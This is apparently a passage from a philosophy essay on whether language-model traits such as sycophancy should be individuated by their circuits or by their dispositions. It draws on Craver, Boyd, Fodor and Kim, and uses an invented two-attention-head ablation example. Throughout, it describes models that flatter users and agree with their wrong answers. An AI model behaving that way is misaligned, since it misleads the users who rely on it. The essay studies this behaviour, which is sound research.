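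Baumgartner and Casini's own proposal, the No De-Coupling theory, turns the objection of 2016 into a definition. If nobody can change a whole without changing at least one of its constituents, then that impossibility can serve to identify them. Let Ψ be the phenomenon, **Φ** a set of candidate parts, and **V** the set of all variables under study. Something is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if it belongs to some set **Φ** that meets four conditions:

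- Parthood: what the members of **Φ** do is always a spatial and temporal part of an instance of Ψ.
- Coupling: anything in **V** that causes Ψ also acts, by a separate route, on at least one member of **Φ**.
- Minimality: removing any member from **Φ** would break the coupling.
- No De-Coupling: the coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to **V**.

In the relay race, every cause of the total time changes some runner's time. If we leave one runner off the list, a cause that slows only her will change the total without changing the time of any runner still on the list. All the runners are therefore constituents. On this theory, the bicycle bracket is not a constituent of the bicycle's movement, because the two share no causes.

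The definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so it separates constituents from everything else, as Craver originally wanted. But it refers to every cause that anyone might add to the study, so no finite list of experiments can prove that a part meets it. Researchers can only search for a cause that breaks the coupling and become more confident as they fail to find one. They can complete matched experiments, but can't use them to rule anything out.

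### Two heads that each suffice

Redundant parts illustrate this difference. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, and the user states a wrong answer to each. Two of the model's attention heads carry the user's opinion, and either one is enough to make the model agree. Researchers silence the heads separately and then together.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Agrees with the user (of 1,000) |
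|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 800 |
| Silent | Active | 800 |
| Active | Silent | 800 |
| Silent | Silent | 50 |

When the user states no opinion, the model gives the same wrong answers to 50 questions. If researchers activate head 1 alone, to the level it reaches in ordinary conversations, the number of such answers rises to 800. They also find that both heads are active whenever the model defers to a stated opinion.

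Head 1 passes the stimulation and observation experiments and meets the matching condition. It fails the blocking experiment, because agreement stays at 800 cases without it. Head 2 gives the same results. The matched experiments therefore don't establish that either head belongs to the mechanism. If passing were necessary, researchers would have to exclude both heads, even though silencing the pair removes 750 of the 800 cases. Craver and colleagues give the example of a person's two kidneys, each of which can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. Removing one usually makes no detectable difference because the other compensates, which is another reason they don't present their test as necessary.

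The experiment that reveals the redundancy is to repeat the blocking experiment on head 1 with head 2 already silent:

- Effect of silencing head 1 while head 2 is active: 800 − 800 = 0
- Effect of silencing head 1 while head 2 is silent: 800 − 50 = 750

If the heads' contributions were additive, the two effects would be equal. The gap of 750 shows that each head compensates for the other.

The table above doesn't show whether both heads normally contribute to the answer. Head 1 might be a backup that becomes active only when head 2 is ablated, and the table would look the same. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions a similar case, the "Hydra effect", in which later layers compensate for ablated ones. To check for a backup, researchers have to record head 1 while head 2 works normally. If head 1 is active then, both heads can be part of the causal path from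 the user's opinion to the answer. A backup would be inactive, so it would not belong to the mechanism that operates in ordinary conversations, although it would belong to the one that takes over after the ablation.

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which heads to pair. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that methods which ablate one component at a time will miss redundant causes, and that researchers may have to search over sets of components. With 100 heads, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. It takes fewer tests to silence all 100 and restore each one by itself. In the invented model, restoring head 1 alone would bring agreement back to 800. But this method misses heads that work only in combination, since restoring one without the others does nothing. Ablating single heads would catch those, so researchers have reason to do both.

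Philosophers have also tried to define constitutive relevance so that redundant parts qualify. Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as constituents because each belongs to some minimal set that meets their conditions, though possibly not to the same set. Couch adapts J. L. Mackie's account of causes, defining a relevant part as an "insufficient but nonredundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient mechanism". Heads 1 and 2 each fit this definition. Neither can produce an answer by itself, but either one, together with the later layers that use its signal, is enough to make the model agree, and those layers would not produce agreement without a signal from one of the heads.

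The model therefore seems to have two overlapping mechanisms for one behaviour under Couch's definition. Craver and colleagues allow a single process to branch and contain redundancies, which would make the two heads parts of one mechanism. The experiments don't support one description over the other. Anyone who splits traits wherever mechanisms differ will have to choose between the two descriptions before deciding whether this model has one trait or two.

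## From explaining a trait to classifying it by mechanism

A mechanist who wants to conclude that two traits are different because their mechanisms differ needs a rule for splitting kinds. The best-known source of such a rule is a theory the philosopher Richard Boyd developed starting in the late 1980s.

### Kinds as clusters of properties

A natural kind is a category that reflects a real division in the world, not just a convenient way of sorting things. On the traditional view, each natural kind has an essence, a property that all and only its members have. Biology fits this view badly. For example, a horse that has lost a leg is still a horse. Boyd proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters, whose members can lack some of the properties in the cluster. Such a kind consists of properties that tend to occur together and a mechanism that keeps them together, roughly as a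 thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady.

The mechanism is meant to explain why the kind is useful for prediction. If the properties occurred together by accident, finding some of them in a new case would give no reason to expect the others.

In multiple sclerosis, for example, immune cells called T cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that damage more of it. This mechanism explains why patients may lose vision, why lesions appear on their brain scans, why drugs that dampen the immune system often help, and why the illness tends to get worse. De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* that if diseases are natural kinds, then two patients have the same disease if and only if the same mechanism underlies their illnesses. She means the mechanism at work in the patient, not the historical cause. Smoking can lead to lung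 cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, but these are two different diseases.

A trait might also be this sort of kind. Several behaviours could tend to occur together in a model because one mechanism produces them all, and a researcher who observed some could then expect the rest.

### Splitting and lumping

Craver inferred from Boyd's view that scientists should split a cluster of properties if two mechanisms explain it, and lump together two supposedly distinct kinds if one mechanism explains both. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give examples from psychiatry. Under this rule, psychiatrists should divide schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two kinds of mechanism, and merge major and minor depression if they turned out to share one.

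The best argument for the rule is that it improves predictions. Suppose engineers retrain model A to weaken its early heads, and A stops giving way to users. If they classify A and B together, they may expect the same treatment to work on B. It probably won't, because B gives way through a different mechanism. But this argument supports splitting only for certain predictions. Someone who wants to predict how often each model will mislead its users can lump A and B together without predicting any less accurately, as long as they behave alike.

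Boyd's view also doesn't require each kind to have just one mechanism. *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011), which Craver co-wrote, defines disorders by networks of mechanisms that act at several levels and reinforce one another. On this version, a psychiatrist who found two mechanisms behind a disorder would also have to show that they work separately before splitting it, because both may belong to the network that holds the cluster together.

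### Clusters without mechanisms

A stable cluster of properties may not need a mechanism. Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, gives the example of elementary particles. Every up quark has a spin of ½, a charge of ⅔ and a baryon number of ⅓, and it may be a fundamental law that these properties go together. Having a mechanism also doesn't guarantee stability. The thermostat in Slater's guest room won't keep the temperature steady if the wiring is unreliable. He proposes to define kinds by the stability of their clusters, whatever produces it.

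This proposal favours the dispositional answer, since a stable enough pattern of behaviour could count as a trait whatever its mechanism. But quarks are a poor model for traits, because no fundamental law makes a chatbot that flatters its users also go along with their mistakes. Something in the model or its training must explain why the two behaviours occur together. Onishi and Serpico argue that stability alone isn't enough to support some scientific inferences, which depend on what scientists believe about the underlying process. Predicting a model's behaviour in an unfamiliar setting could be one such inference, since a researcher who knows what produces the pattern has a better chance of anticipating where it won't hold.

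### Two memories and two selves

Craver had examined splitting earlier, in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004). A realizer is the lower-level state or mechanism in virtue of which a system has a higher-level property. Dissociable realization occurs when what scientists took for one kind turns out to have two or more independent realizers within the same system. In multiple realization, by contrast, one kind has different realizers in different cases. If A and B share a trait, they would be an example of multiple realization, because each has only one mechanism for it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better candidate for dissociable realization, because Chen and colleagues found evidence of both mechanisms in it.

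Craver compares two arguments that have the same form. One divides memory into two kinds, and the other concludes that the unified self is an illusion.

| Step | Memory | The self |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent disruption | Declarative and procedural memory can fail independently | Conscious object recognition and visually guided action can fail independently |
| 2. From disruption to realizers | Phenomena that can fail independently have distinct realizers | The same premise |
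| 3. Distinct realizers (from 1 and 2) | The two kinds of memory have distinct realizers | The two visual abilities have distinct realizers |
| 4. No dissociable realization | An instance of a natural kind has exactly one realizer, so two realizers mean two kinds | The same premise |
| 5. Conclusion | Declarative and procedural memory are distinct kinds | No single self is responsible for both abilities |

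The evidence that declarative and procedural memory can fail independently begins with a patient known as H.M. Surgeons removed his hippocampus on both sides of the brain to relieve life-threatening epileptic seizures. Afterwards he could no longer retain new declarative memories, which are memories of facts and events. He could still read, recall much of his childhood and learn new skills, an ability that depends on procedural memory. His case shows that declarative memory can fail while procedural memory survives, but it doesn't show the reverse. Researchers also drew on animal studies.

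Craver mentions David Plaut's argument that damage can disrupt two categories of memory independently even though a single neural network realizes both. If Plaut is right, independent failure is evidence of separate mechanisms but doesn't prove that they exist.

Step 4 moves the argument from explanation to classification. It is narrower than the rule for splitting and lumping because it doesn't require scientists to merge kinds that turn out to share a realizer, as rusting, burning and breathing perhaps do. It also wouldn't separate model A from model B, since neither has two realizers for giving way. To separate them, a mechanist needs the broader rule, which applies to different mechanisms in different systems.

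The memory case is also weaker support for classifying by mechanism than it first appears. Psychologists had distinguished declarative from procedural memory before H.M. was studied, and they can tell cognitive abilities apart by accepted methods without knowing the mechanisms that realize them. The evidence from his brain strengthened a distinction they already had other reasons to draw.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran made the argument about the self in 1998. A circle looks up to 30% larger among small circles than among large ones. But when a poker chip replaces the central circle and people reach for it, their fingers open to the right width. A patient known as D.F., who had brain damage from carbon monoxide, could not recognise the shapes of objects by sight, yet she could put a letter through a slot without error. One visual pathway supports conscious recognition and another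 guides the hand. Ramachandran inferred that no single self is in charge of both.

Craver thinks the evidence for distinct mechanisms is, if anything, stronger for the self than for memory. He still doubts the conclusion, partly because the idea of a self is useful in research on topics such as mirror self-recognition and dissociative identity disorder. He asks why the self can't be a bundle of these separate abilities. Treating it as a bundle means rejecting step 4 for selves, and he needs a reason to reject it that doesn't also make the two kinds of memory count as one.

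### Differences in context and origin

Kidneys show that step 4 is too strong as it stands. Either kidney can work without the other, so step 4 would imply that a healthy person's blood undergoes two kinds of filtering. A more reasonable count is two mechanisms of the same kind doing one job. Craver also imagines two realizers that are each necessary for an activity but produce only meaningless lurches and hiccups when they operate alone. Researchers could separate the mechanisms but could not intelligibly describe two activities.

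He therefore adds that scientists should split a kind only if they can distinguish the proposed new kinds by their context (what triggers them and what role they play) or by their origin. Declarative and procedural memory differ in both respects. People form declarative memories when they learn facts or live through events, and procedural memories when they practise. Procedural memory appeared earlier in evolution, since even sea slugs have it, and it develops earlier in childhood.

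In one passage, Craver states this condition as a difference in either context or origin, but in another he seems to require both. If A and B respond alike in every situation, they don't differ in context. The stricter version then rules out splitting the trait, and the looser version allows it only if the models acquired their dispositions in different ways, for example through different training. Different circuits aren't enough under either version. If a bare expression of doubt sways B but not A, the models do differ in context, but then the dispositional answer can separate them too. A mechanist who accepts Craver's condition will therefore disagree with the dispositional answer much less often than one who relies on the splitting rule alone.

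But this condition doesn't rescue the self. The two visual pathways receive different information, support different behaviour and evolved at different times, so they meet the condition as easily as the two kinds of memory do.

### Why mice don't split

Craver's solution depends on the difference between entities and activities. Biologists didn't divide mice into several kinds when they learned that each mouse contains innumerable mechanisms. A mouse's parts are whatever lies inside its boundaries, but a mechanism's parts are only those that help explain some activity. As with the roundworm, mechanisms explain what a mouse does, not the mouse itself. Mice are a robust kind partly because they have many properties that regularly occur together, with many mechanisms behind them.

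Memory is an activity, so we can divide it into kinds by the different sets of parts relevant to it. But Craver treats the self as an entity. A self is a centre of awareness, an agent, a narrator and a store of autobiographical memories, and we should not expect one mechanism to explain all of these. H.M., for example, lost one of these capacities without losing his self.

For language models, the distinction suggests that a single trait might split in two while the model's character as a whole does not. Giving way to a user's mistake is something a model does, and if two independent mechanisms produce it, it might be two traits. A character is more like a self in that it contains many dispositions, so finding that a model's honesty and sense of humour have separate circuits would be no reason to deny that it has a character.

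The comparison isn't exact, because a character, unlike a mouse, has no boundary in space. The same reasoning might also justify keeping a broad trait like sycophancy as one trait. Someone could ask why sycophancy can't be a bundle of separable dispositions, just as Craver asks about the self. His distinction doesn't settle the matter, because a broad trait is both something a model does and a cluster of narrower tendencies.

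Some properties remain single even when their realizers are of several kinds. A sandpile that contains ten grades of sand still has only one mass. If a trait were likewise just the sum of many small contributions, researchers could divide the contributors in countless ways without finding more than one trait. Splitting a trait makes more sense near the other end of Craver's continuum, where particular parts account for most of it and their organisation matters.

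### Where convention enters

Even where splitting is appropriate, mechanisms may not determine how to split. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) argues that three decisions depend partly on human conventions that scientists can't eliminate.

Classifying by mechanism requires deciding which mechanism defines the kind, because the mechanisms that produced a thing may differ from those at work in it now. Onishi and Serpico describe how different causes can lead to the same cluster of symptoms in HIV infection. In tertiary syphilis, they write, one original cause leads to different underlying mechanisms, and so to different symptoms, depending on the context. A doctor who wants to prevent a disease may classify cases by how patients acquired it, while one who wants to treat it may classify them by what is happening in the body. Someone classifying AI models can similarly choose between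 the training that produced a trait and the circuit that now underlies it.

Researchers must also decide when two mechanisms are of the same type. No two hippocampi are identical in the number, shape and arrangement of their cells. If every difference counted, there would be as many kinds of mechanism for encoding declarative memories as there are hippocampi. Craver argues that counting only differences that affect behaviour doesn't help, because any detectable difference has some effect. He adds that people's interests determine which effects are too small to matter.

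Boyd's view can't supply the missing standard without a regress. If two clusters belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism produces them, something must make those mechanisms the same kind. Appealing to a further mechanism raises the same question, and appealing to the kinds of parts in the mechanisms requires a way to classify the parts. Slater allows that the regress may in some cases end in simpler kinds that have essences, but he sees little reason to expect this always to happen in biology.

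A researcher still has to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and that depends on what they want to explain. The experiments on the model with two redundant heads fit one branching mechanism and two overlapping mechanisms equally well.

Classification is still not arbitrary, because once a researcher has chosen to classify by circuits, and has chosen a level of detail and boundaries, the facts about A and B determine the answer. But someone with other interests could make different choices without getting any fact wrong. Muhammad Ali Khalidi has replaced Boyd's mechanisms with a looser notion, on which natural kinds are highly connected nodes in causal networks. Onishi and Serpico argue that kinds still depend on human interests under this account.

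### Against a single taxonomy of the mind

Different purposes may even require different classifications within one science. In *Categorizing the Mental*, Hochstein opposes the view that psychology and neuroscience should look for a single correct set of mental categories. One example of that view is Paul Griffiths's argument that these sciences should give up the general category of emotion because it covers several unrelated kinds of states and processes. Griffiths compares emotion to jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that geologists have to study separately.

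Hochstein replies that geologists still find the category "jade" useful. Both minerals typically occur with serpentinite, and both record processes that occur where tectonic plates converge. Geologists therefore have reason to group the minerals together when studying those processes, and to separate them when studying their composition. Similarly, physicists treat water as a collection of particles when they study diffusion, but as a continuous fluid when they predict its flow through a pipe.

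Jade can be classified by its composition or by how it formed. Both classifications have a causal basis, so a mechanist could accept the example and add only that there is more than one mechanism to classify by. Water is a harder case. The continuous model successfully predicts flow even though it misdescribes what water consists of, which suggests that a category can be scientifically valuable without matching the underlying structure.

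Hochstein argues that psychologists shouldn't abandon "emotion" simply because it doesn't fit one ideal scheme. He allows that they may eventually abandon it, and he doesn't conclude that every category is as good as any other. His argument is therefore a reason not to ban the word "sycophancy" just because it covers two mechanisms. It is a weaker objection to someone who keeps the word for convenience but believes it names two different traits, since a category can be useful without being a natural kind.

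### Traits in evolutionary biology

Biologists face a similar problem when they decide what counts as one trait of an organism. *Consciousness at sea* describes the problem as largely unresolved in evolutionary theory and rarely addressed in cognitive science. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper look different and have different uses, but biologists count them as forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. Corresponding parts in different species can develop through quite different causes, so a shared process of development doesn't always explain what makes them the same.

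James DiFrisco, Alan Love and Günter Wagner responded with a theory of character identity mechanisms. (In biology, a "character" is a trait of an organism, not its personality.) On this theory, one conserved mechanism determines which body part develops, while other mechanisms influence its form. The identity mechanism remains recognisable even as evolution changes the causes that lead up to it and the shape that results. In *Adaptationism and Trait Individuation* (2023), DiFrisco and Ramsey explain that the mechanism's components depend on the kind of part. A cell type's mechanism is a complex of transcription factors (proteins that control gene activity), and an organ's is a network of signalling pathways between cells.

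This way of classifying by mechanism is more selective than the splitting rule. Two forelimbs can differ in many of the mechanisms that shape them and still be the same trait, because only the identity mechanism counts. A similar theory of language models would let researchers ignore most differences between A's circuit and B's, if they could find a component that determines which trait it is. But biologists can trace an identity mechanism through a line of descent, and no such line connects two separately trained models.

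Even within biology, the theory is limited to cells, tissues and organs and doesn't cover their properties. DiFrisco and Ramsey also note that biologists haven't worked out the mechanism in detail for most traits. *Spatially and Temporally Distributed Complexity* (2022) cautions against assuming that each feature of a body corresponds to one module that controls its development. Because the theory doesn't cover behavioural dispositions, it offers a way to think about a model's traits but no evidence about them.

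Other biologists distinguish traits by function, meaning their contribution to survival and reproduction or their capacity to respond to natural selection. This can yield a huge number of traits. In a 1992 experiment, selective breeding changed the shape of a region of a fly's wing less than 0.2 millimetres across, with little effect on the rest of the wing. If responding to selection is enough to make something a trait, the wing is a trait, and so are many overlapping patches of it.

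In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco (2025) compares functional individuation with two alternatives, descriptive and developmental individuation. He argues that the methods aren't equivalent and that different scientific tasks call for different ones. He also offers two evolutionary hypotheses about why functional and developmental traits don't coincide. For example, a bat's wing and a fly's wing both serve for flight, but only the bat's is a modified forelimb. Like functional individuation, the dispositional answer concerns what a trait does, but it makes no reference to natural selection.

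How researchers individuate traits can also determine what they find. DiFrisco and Ramsey discuss the claim that most traits are adaptations, meaning that natural selection shaped them. If biologists count something as a trait only when selection has shaped it, the claim becomes true by definition, so they need a way of individuating traits that doesn't presuppose the answer. Similarly, if researchers define an AI model's traits by their mechanisms, they can't then present it as a discovery that each trait has its own mechanism.

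## The argument that psychological kinds do not depend on their realizers

Many philosophers of mind would reject even a carefully refined version of the splitting rule. They hold that psychology is autonomous, meaning that its kinds and explanations do not depend on their realizers. On this view, a psychologist who finds two mechanisms behind one mental state has learned something about how creatures come to be in that state, but does not yet have a reason to split it into two kinds. The idea grew out of a dispute in the 1960s about whether pain is a brain state.

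### Octopuses, hunger and a square peg

Identity theorists such as J. J. C. Smart held that pain is a brain state, much as temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, pointed out that this requires a physical-chemical state that the brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Identity theorists also need such a state for every other psychological condition, so one counterexample would refute them. Putnam thought hunger was very likely a counterexample, because mammals and octopuses both get hungry, but probably not through the same chemistry.

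Putnam didn't claim to have proved that pain has different physical bases in different species. Octopuses and mammals evolved nearly identical eyes from different kinds of cells, so evolution might also have converged on a single physical basis for pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* separates his premise, that distinct physical kinds can realize each mental kind, from the inference that no mental kind is identical with a physical kind. Later critics have attacked both the premise and the inference.

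Putnam hypothesized that pain is a functional state. He described organisms by a machine table, which gives, for each combination of internal state and sensory input, the probabilities of the next state and of each output. In a simplified example, an animal in state H that sees food eats it with probability 0.9 and moves to state F, in which it ignores food. On this view, H is hunger because of its place in the table, and any creature with two states related in this way has hunger, whatever its chemistry.

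In another essay, Putnam made a similar point about explanation. A board has two holes, one round and one square, each an inch across. A square peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through the square hole but not the round one, because it is more than an inch from corner to corner (about 1.34 inches for a 0.95-inch peg). This explanation requires only geometry and the rigidity of the peg and board, so it works equally well for wood and steel. Putnam held that a deduction from the positions of all the particles would not explain the result, because it would bury the relevant facts among irrelevant ones.

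That seems too strong, since anyone who asks why the peg is rigid needs to know about its particles. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, Sober distinguishes the claim that physics can explain every event that a science like psychology explains from the claim that it can explain every psychological law. The peg example refutes neither claim, because physics could still explain what happens to each peg, one material at a time. The example shows that the difference between wood and steel doesn't matter for some questions.

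### Why economists don't divide money by its material

An identity theorist could reply to Putnam by defining "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state. Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc, and Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, tried to explain what was wrong with it. The special sciences are all the sciences other than basic physics, including psychology and economics.

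In a simple reduction, each higher-level term has one lower-level counterpart. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives the example of the cooks' law that baking soda bubbles when mixed with something sour. Chemists can derive this law by identifying baking soda with NaHCO₃, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide. Fodor gave the general form of such a reduction, where S₁ and S₂ are psychological kinds and P₁ and P₂ are physical kinds:

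- Psychological law: S₁x → S₂x (S₁ events bring about S₂ events)
- Bridge laws: S₁x ⇄ P₁x and S₂x ⇄ P₂x
- Physical law: P₁x → P₂x

If different creatures realize a psychological kind S differently, the bridge has to list the alternatives:

Sx ⇄ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

The symbol ∨ means "or". Fodor accepted that such a statement could be true but denied that it would be a law, because he thought that laws connect kinds and that the list on the right is not a physical kind. He used a science's "kinds" to mean, roughly, the categories that appear in its laws.

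Someone might object that the list does appear in a law. If each physical state on the list lawfully produces some realizer of the psychological effect, then the whole list seems to lawfully produce the list of those realizers. Fodor replied that it is a law that sunlight on green plants causes carbohydrate synthesis, and a law that friction causes heat. But he didn't think it was a further law that sunlight on green plants or friction causes carbohydrate synthesis or heat, even though this follows logically from the two laws. He allowed that one could disagree, but said that anyone who did would need another account of what a kind is.

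Fodor's main example was money. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, is about monetary exchanges. People may exchange strings of shell beads, hand over dollar bills or sign cheques. Each exchange is a physical event. Fodor used the term "token physicalism" for the general claim that all the events the sciences talk about are physical. But a physical description that covered every exchange would be a huge list, and to support a law it would also have to cover every monetary system that people *could* have. Fodor wrote that it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if such a description matched a physical kind.

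Fodor also considered a version of the splitting rule, under which scientists would recognise a new special-science kind wherever the physical kinds differ. Economists would then have as many kinds of monetary system as there are physical realizations of money. Their generalisations would have no exceptions, but only because almost no generalisations would be left. Fodor argued that scientists instead keep the broad kind and tolerate exceptions. An exception occurs when one realizer of S₁ has no lawful connection to any realizer of S₂, and a lower-level science can explain why. Similarly, if sycophantic models generally agree more with confident users but one doesn't, its circuit might explain the exception without showing that the model lacks the trait.

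Fodor thought that the point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to special-science laws, and that scientists could do this without matching each special-science kind to a physical kind. He could therefore accept much of what mechanists say about explanation while rejecting the inference that psychological kinds should be classified by their mechanisms.

### Whether pain is like jade

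Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, granted that psychological states have many realizers, but argued that this undermines psychology's autonomy instead of protecting it. He compared pain to jade, which can be either jadeite or nephrite. If geologists examined millions of samples of jade, found them all green, and then discovered that every sample was jadeite, they would have strong evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite.

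A generalisation is projectible if observing cases that fit it gives people reason to expect the next case to fit too. "Jade is green" isn't projectible in the ordinary way, because green samples of one jade mineral, jadeite, give no reason to expect the other, nephrite, to be green. Projectibility matters for classification because philosophers often require natural kinds to support induction, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) notes.

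Kim also showed that not every such disjunction is projectible. Green emeralds fit the generalisation "everything that is an emerald or a raven is green". If they confirmed it, they would also confirm its implication that ravens are green.

He then applied the point to pain. Suppose psychologists have good evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. Should they expect the same of Martians, whose brains work quite differently? If psychological regularities hold because of physical ones, as most functionalists believe, the human evidence seems to give them no reason to. Kim turned this into a general argument:

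1. Scientific kinds group things by their causal powers.
2. Each instance of a mental state has the same causal powers as its realizer on that occasion.
3. The different realizers of a mental state have different causal powers.
4. The instances of that mental state therefore don't form a single scientific kind.

Fodor could try to reject step 3, but then he would have to give up multiple realization. Kim's discussion of emeralds suggests why. People can divide emeralds into African and non-African ones, but "emeralds are green" remains projectible because the two groups are alike in the relevant ways. If human and Martian realizers of pain were just as alike, they would be one physical kind, and pain would not be multiply realized. So pain is multiply realized only if its realizers differ causally, in which case it shouldn't support induction across species.

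Kim proposed local reductions in place of a general one. Human pain reduces to a human brain state and Martian pain to a Martian one, and each species can have its own scientific psychology. If humans differed enough, each person might need a separate reduction. He wrote that "Psychology remains scientific, though perhaps not a science". He still accepted that creatures are in pain, just as people accept that tables exist even though there are no laws about tables. The general word "pain" expresses a useful concept but may not pick out a single property.

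Applied to models A and B, this would leave "sycophancy" in use as a word, with two scientific kinds behind it.

### Fodor's reply to Kim

In "Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years", Fodor (1997) accepted that jade isn't projectible but denied that pain is like jade. Being jade is nothing more than being jadeite or nephrite, so no third mineral could be jade. For a functionalist, being in pain is having some state with the right causes and effects, so a newly discovered creature might be in pain without having any of the known realizers. Being in pain is therefore not the same property as having one of those realizers. Whether pain is projectible is an empirical question, which psychologists can answer by checking whether what they learn from one kind of creature holds for others.

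Kim had anticipated part of this in 1992. He argued that if pain is the property of having one of the states that play a certain role, then it is the property of having one state or another on a list of those states, even if the list is open-ended. So the two philosophers disagreed about when properties are identical, which is hard to settle with evidence from psychology.

A more serious difficulty for Fodor is explaining why very different realizers should produce the same regularities. The title of Loewer (2009), *Why is there anything except physics?*, is a question that Fodor asked while defending himself against Kim. Fodor admitted that he didn't know the answer.

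In some cases, though, shared pressures give a reason to project from one realizer to another that doesn't depend on any similarity between them. Coins and cheques play the same role in trade because people accept both as payment. Animals that seek food when they are short of energy tend to survive whatever their chemistry, so natural selection can produce hunger in very different bodies. If the people who rate a model's answers prefer agreement, training could likewise push two networks towards giving way, even if they do so through different mechanisms.

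Kim's argument is therefore too general, because realizers can differ in many causal powers and still share those that a psychological generalisation is about. McClamrock's *Emergence Unscathed* also rejects his conclusion that multiple realization would disqualify psychological kinds from science. But Kim is right that multiple realization by itself gives no reason to expect the realizers to keep behaving alike. Training shapes a model's replies to the kinds of prompt it contains, so what researchers learn about A's replies to ordinary users may well hold for B. They have less reason to generalise from A to B when the prompts are very unlike anything in training, because nothing has pushed the two models to agree there.

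### How common multiple realization is

Kim and Fodor both assumed that psychological states have many different realizers. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Kinds*, distinguishes this claim from the weaker one that they merely *could*. General considerations about functions and structures can support the weaker claim, but the stronger one requires actual cases.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realization is less common than it looks, because neuroscientists routinely compare species. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century, looked for corresponding areas in other mammals, and much of what researchers know about human vision comes from work on monkeys. These comparisons would make little sense if each species realized vision in its own way.

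Bechtel and Mundale thought that multiple realization looks common because philosophers describe psychology coarsely and brains finely. "Hunger" is broad enough to cover a person and an octopus, whereas a detailed description of the brain distinguishes almost any two animals. A finer description of hunger would also distinguish people from octopuses, since they look for different foods in different ways, and a coarser description of the brain might group them together. If philosophers described psychology and brains at the same level of detail, the psychological and neural kinds might match.

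Comparing species provides the strongest evidence when they are closely related. Monkeys and humans inherited much of their visual system from a common ancestor, so the success of comparing them is weak evidence about octopuses, and even weaker evidence about machines. It is also unclear what would make a description of hunger as detailed as a description of a brain, because there is no common scale for measuring the detail of both.

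Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro proposed a stricter test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). On their account, not every physical difference between two things of the same psychological kind is a case of multiple realization. The things must meet four conditions:

1. One system of classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another system puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that lead the other system to separate them are among the features that lead the first system to group them together.
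4. The difference that the other system picks out is not merely the counterpart of a difference among members of the shared kind.

Shapiro's earlier example of corkscrews shows how the conditions work. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design meet the first two conditions, since both remove corks but are made from different metals. They fail the third because rigidity is what matters for removing corks, and both are rigid. Putnam's wooden and steel pegs fail it for the same reason.

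A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are a better example. The waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that pushes against the rim of the bottle, while the winged one has two toothed arms that raise the screw when someone presses them down. These differences are part of how each removes a cork, so the pair meets the third condition. The fourth condition excludes pairs such as two waiter's corkscrews, one of which has a longer lever and so needs less force. Their difference in build corresponds to a difference in how easily they pull corks, and they are just variants of one design. The waiter's and winged corkscrews differ in design even if they pull the same cork equally easily, so they are a case of multiple realization.

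Polger and Shapiro concluded that multiple realization is rarer than most philosophers had assumed, but they didn't rule it out. Some cases probably pass their test. Khalidi mentions the eyes of arthropods and vertebrates, which both provide sight but have different structures. An insect's compound eye gathers light through many small lenses, while a vertebrate's eye uses one, and this difference is part of how each eye works.

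Psychology's standing also does not depend on multiple realization being common. *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences* describes Shapiro, in earlier work, as denying that multiple realization is widespread while trying to protect the special sciences from the consequences. If creatures that share a psychological state usually share a mechanism, psychological and mechanistic classifications will usually match, and psychologists will lose nothing by keeping their categories.

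### Kinds that cut across one another

Khalidi argues that psychological and neural kinds also fail to match because one neural structure can serve several psychological functions, the reverse of multiple realization. Neuroscientists long associated the hippocampus with episodic memory and navigation. Newer evidence indicates that it also has a role in perception, attention, working memory and language, and no familiar psychological category covers all of these functions.

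A sceptic could reply that each function will turn out to belong to a different part of the hippocampus, which contains tens of millions of neurons. Khalidi answers with research on the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which some single neurons have both sensory and motor functions, and some contribute to opposite behaviours depending on the chemicals around them. He concedes that this doesn't rule out reduction, because neuroscientists might still find a neural counterpart for each function if they also consider a neuron's connections and chemistry.

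His main argument is that scientists often classify cognitive states partly by the thinker's surroundings and history, while neuroscientists usually don't classify neural states this way. Vervet monkeys, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. To explain the calls as a cognitive system, researchers have to mention these predators and the evolutionary pressures that may have produced the calls. Suppose monkeys elsewhere had the same neural circuit, but it had evolved in response to a different predator. A cognitive scientist might classify the two systems as different kinds, although a neuroscientist who looked only at the brains would find no difference.

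If Khalidi is right, cognitive and neural kinds crosscut, meaning they can overlap without either containing the other. Some philosophers hold that natural kinds must form a hierarchy, in which any two overlapping kinds are identical or one includes the other. Crosscutting kinds would break this rule. Khalidi thinks crosscutting rules out even the local reductions that Kim proposed, because knowing everything about one creature's brain wouldn't settle which cognitive kinds its states belong to.

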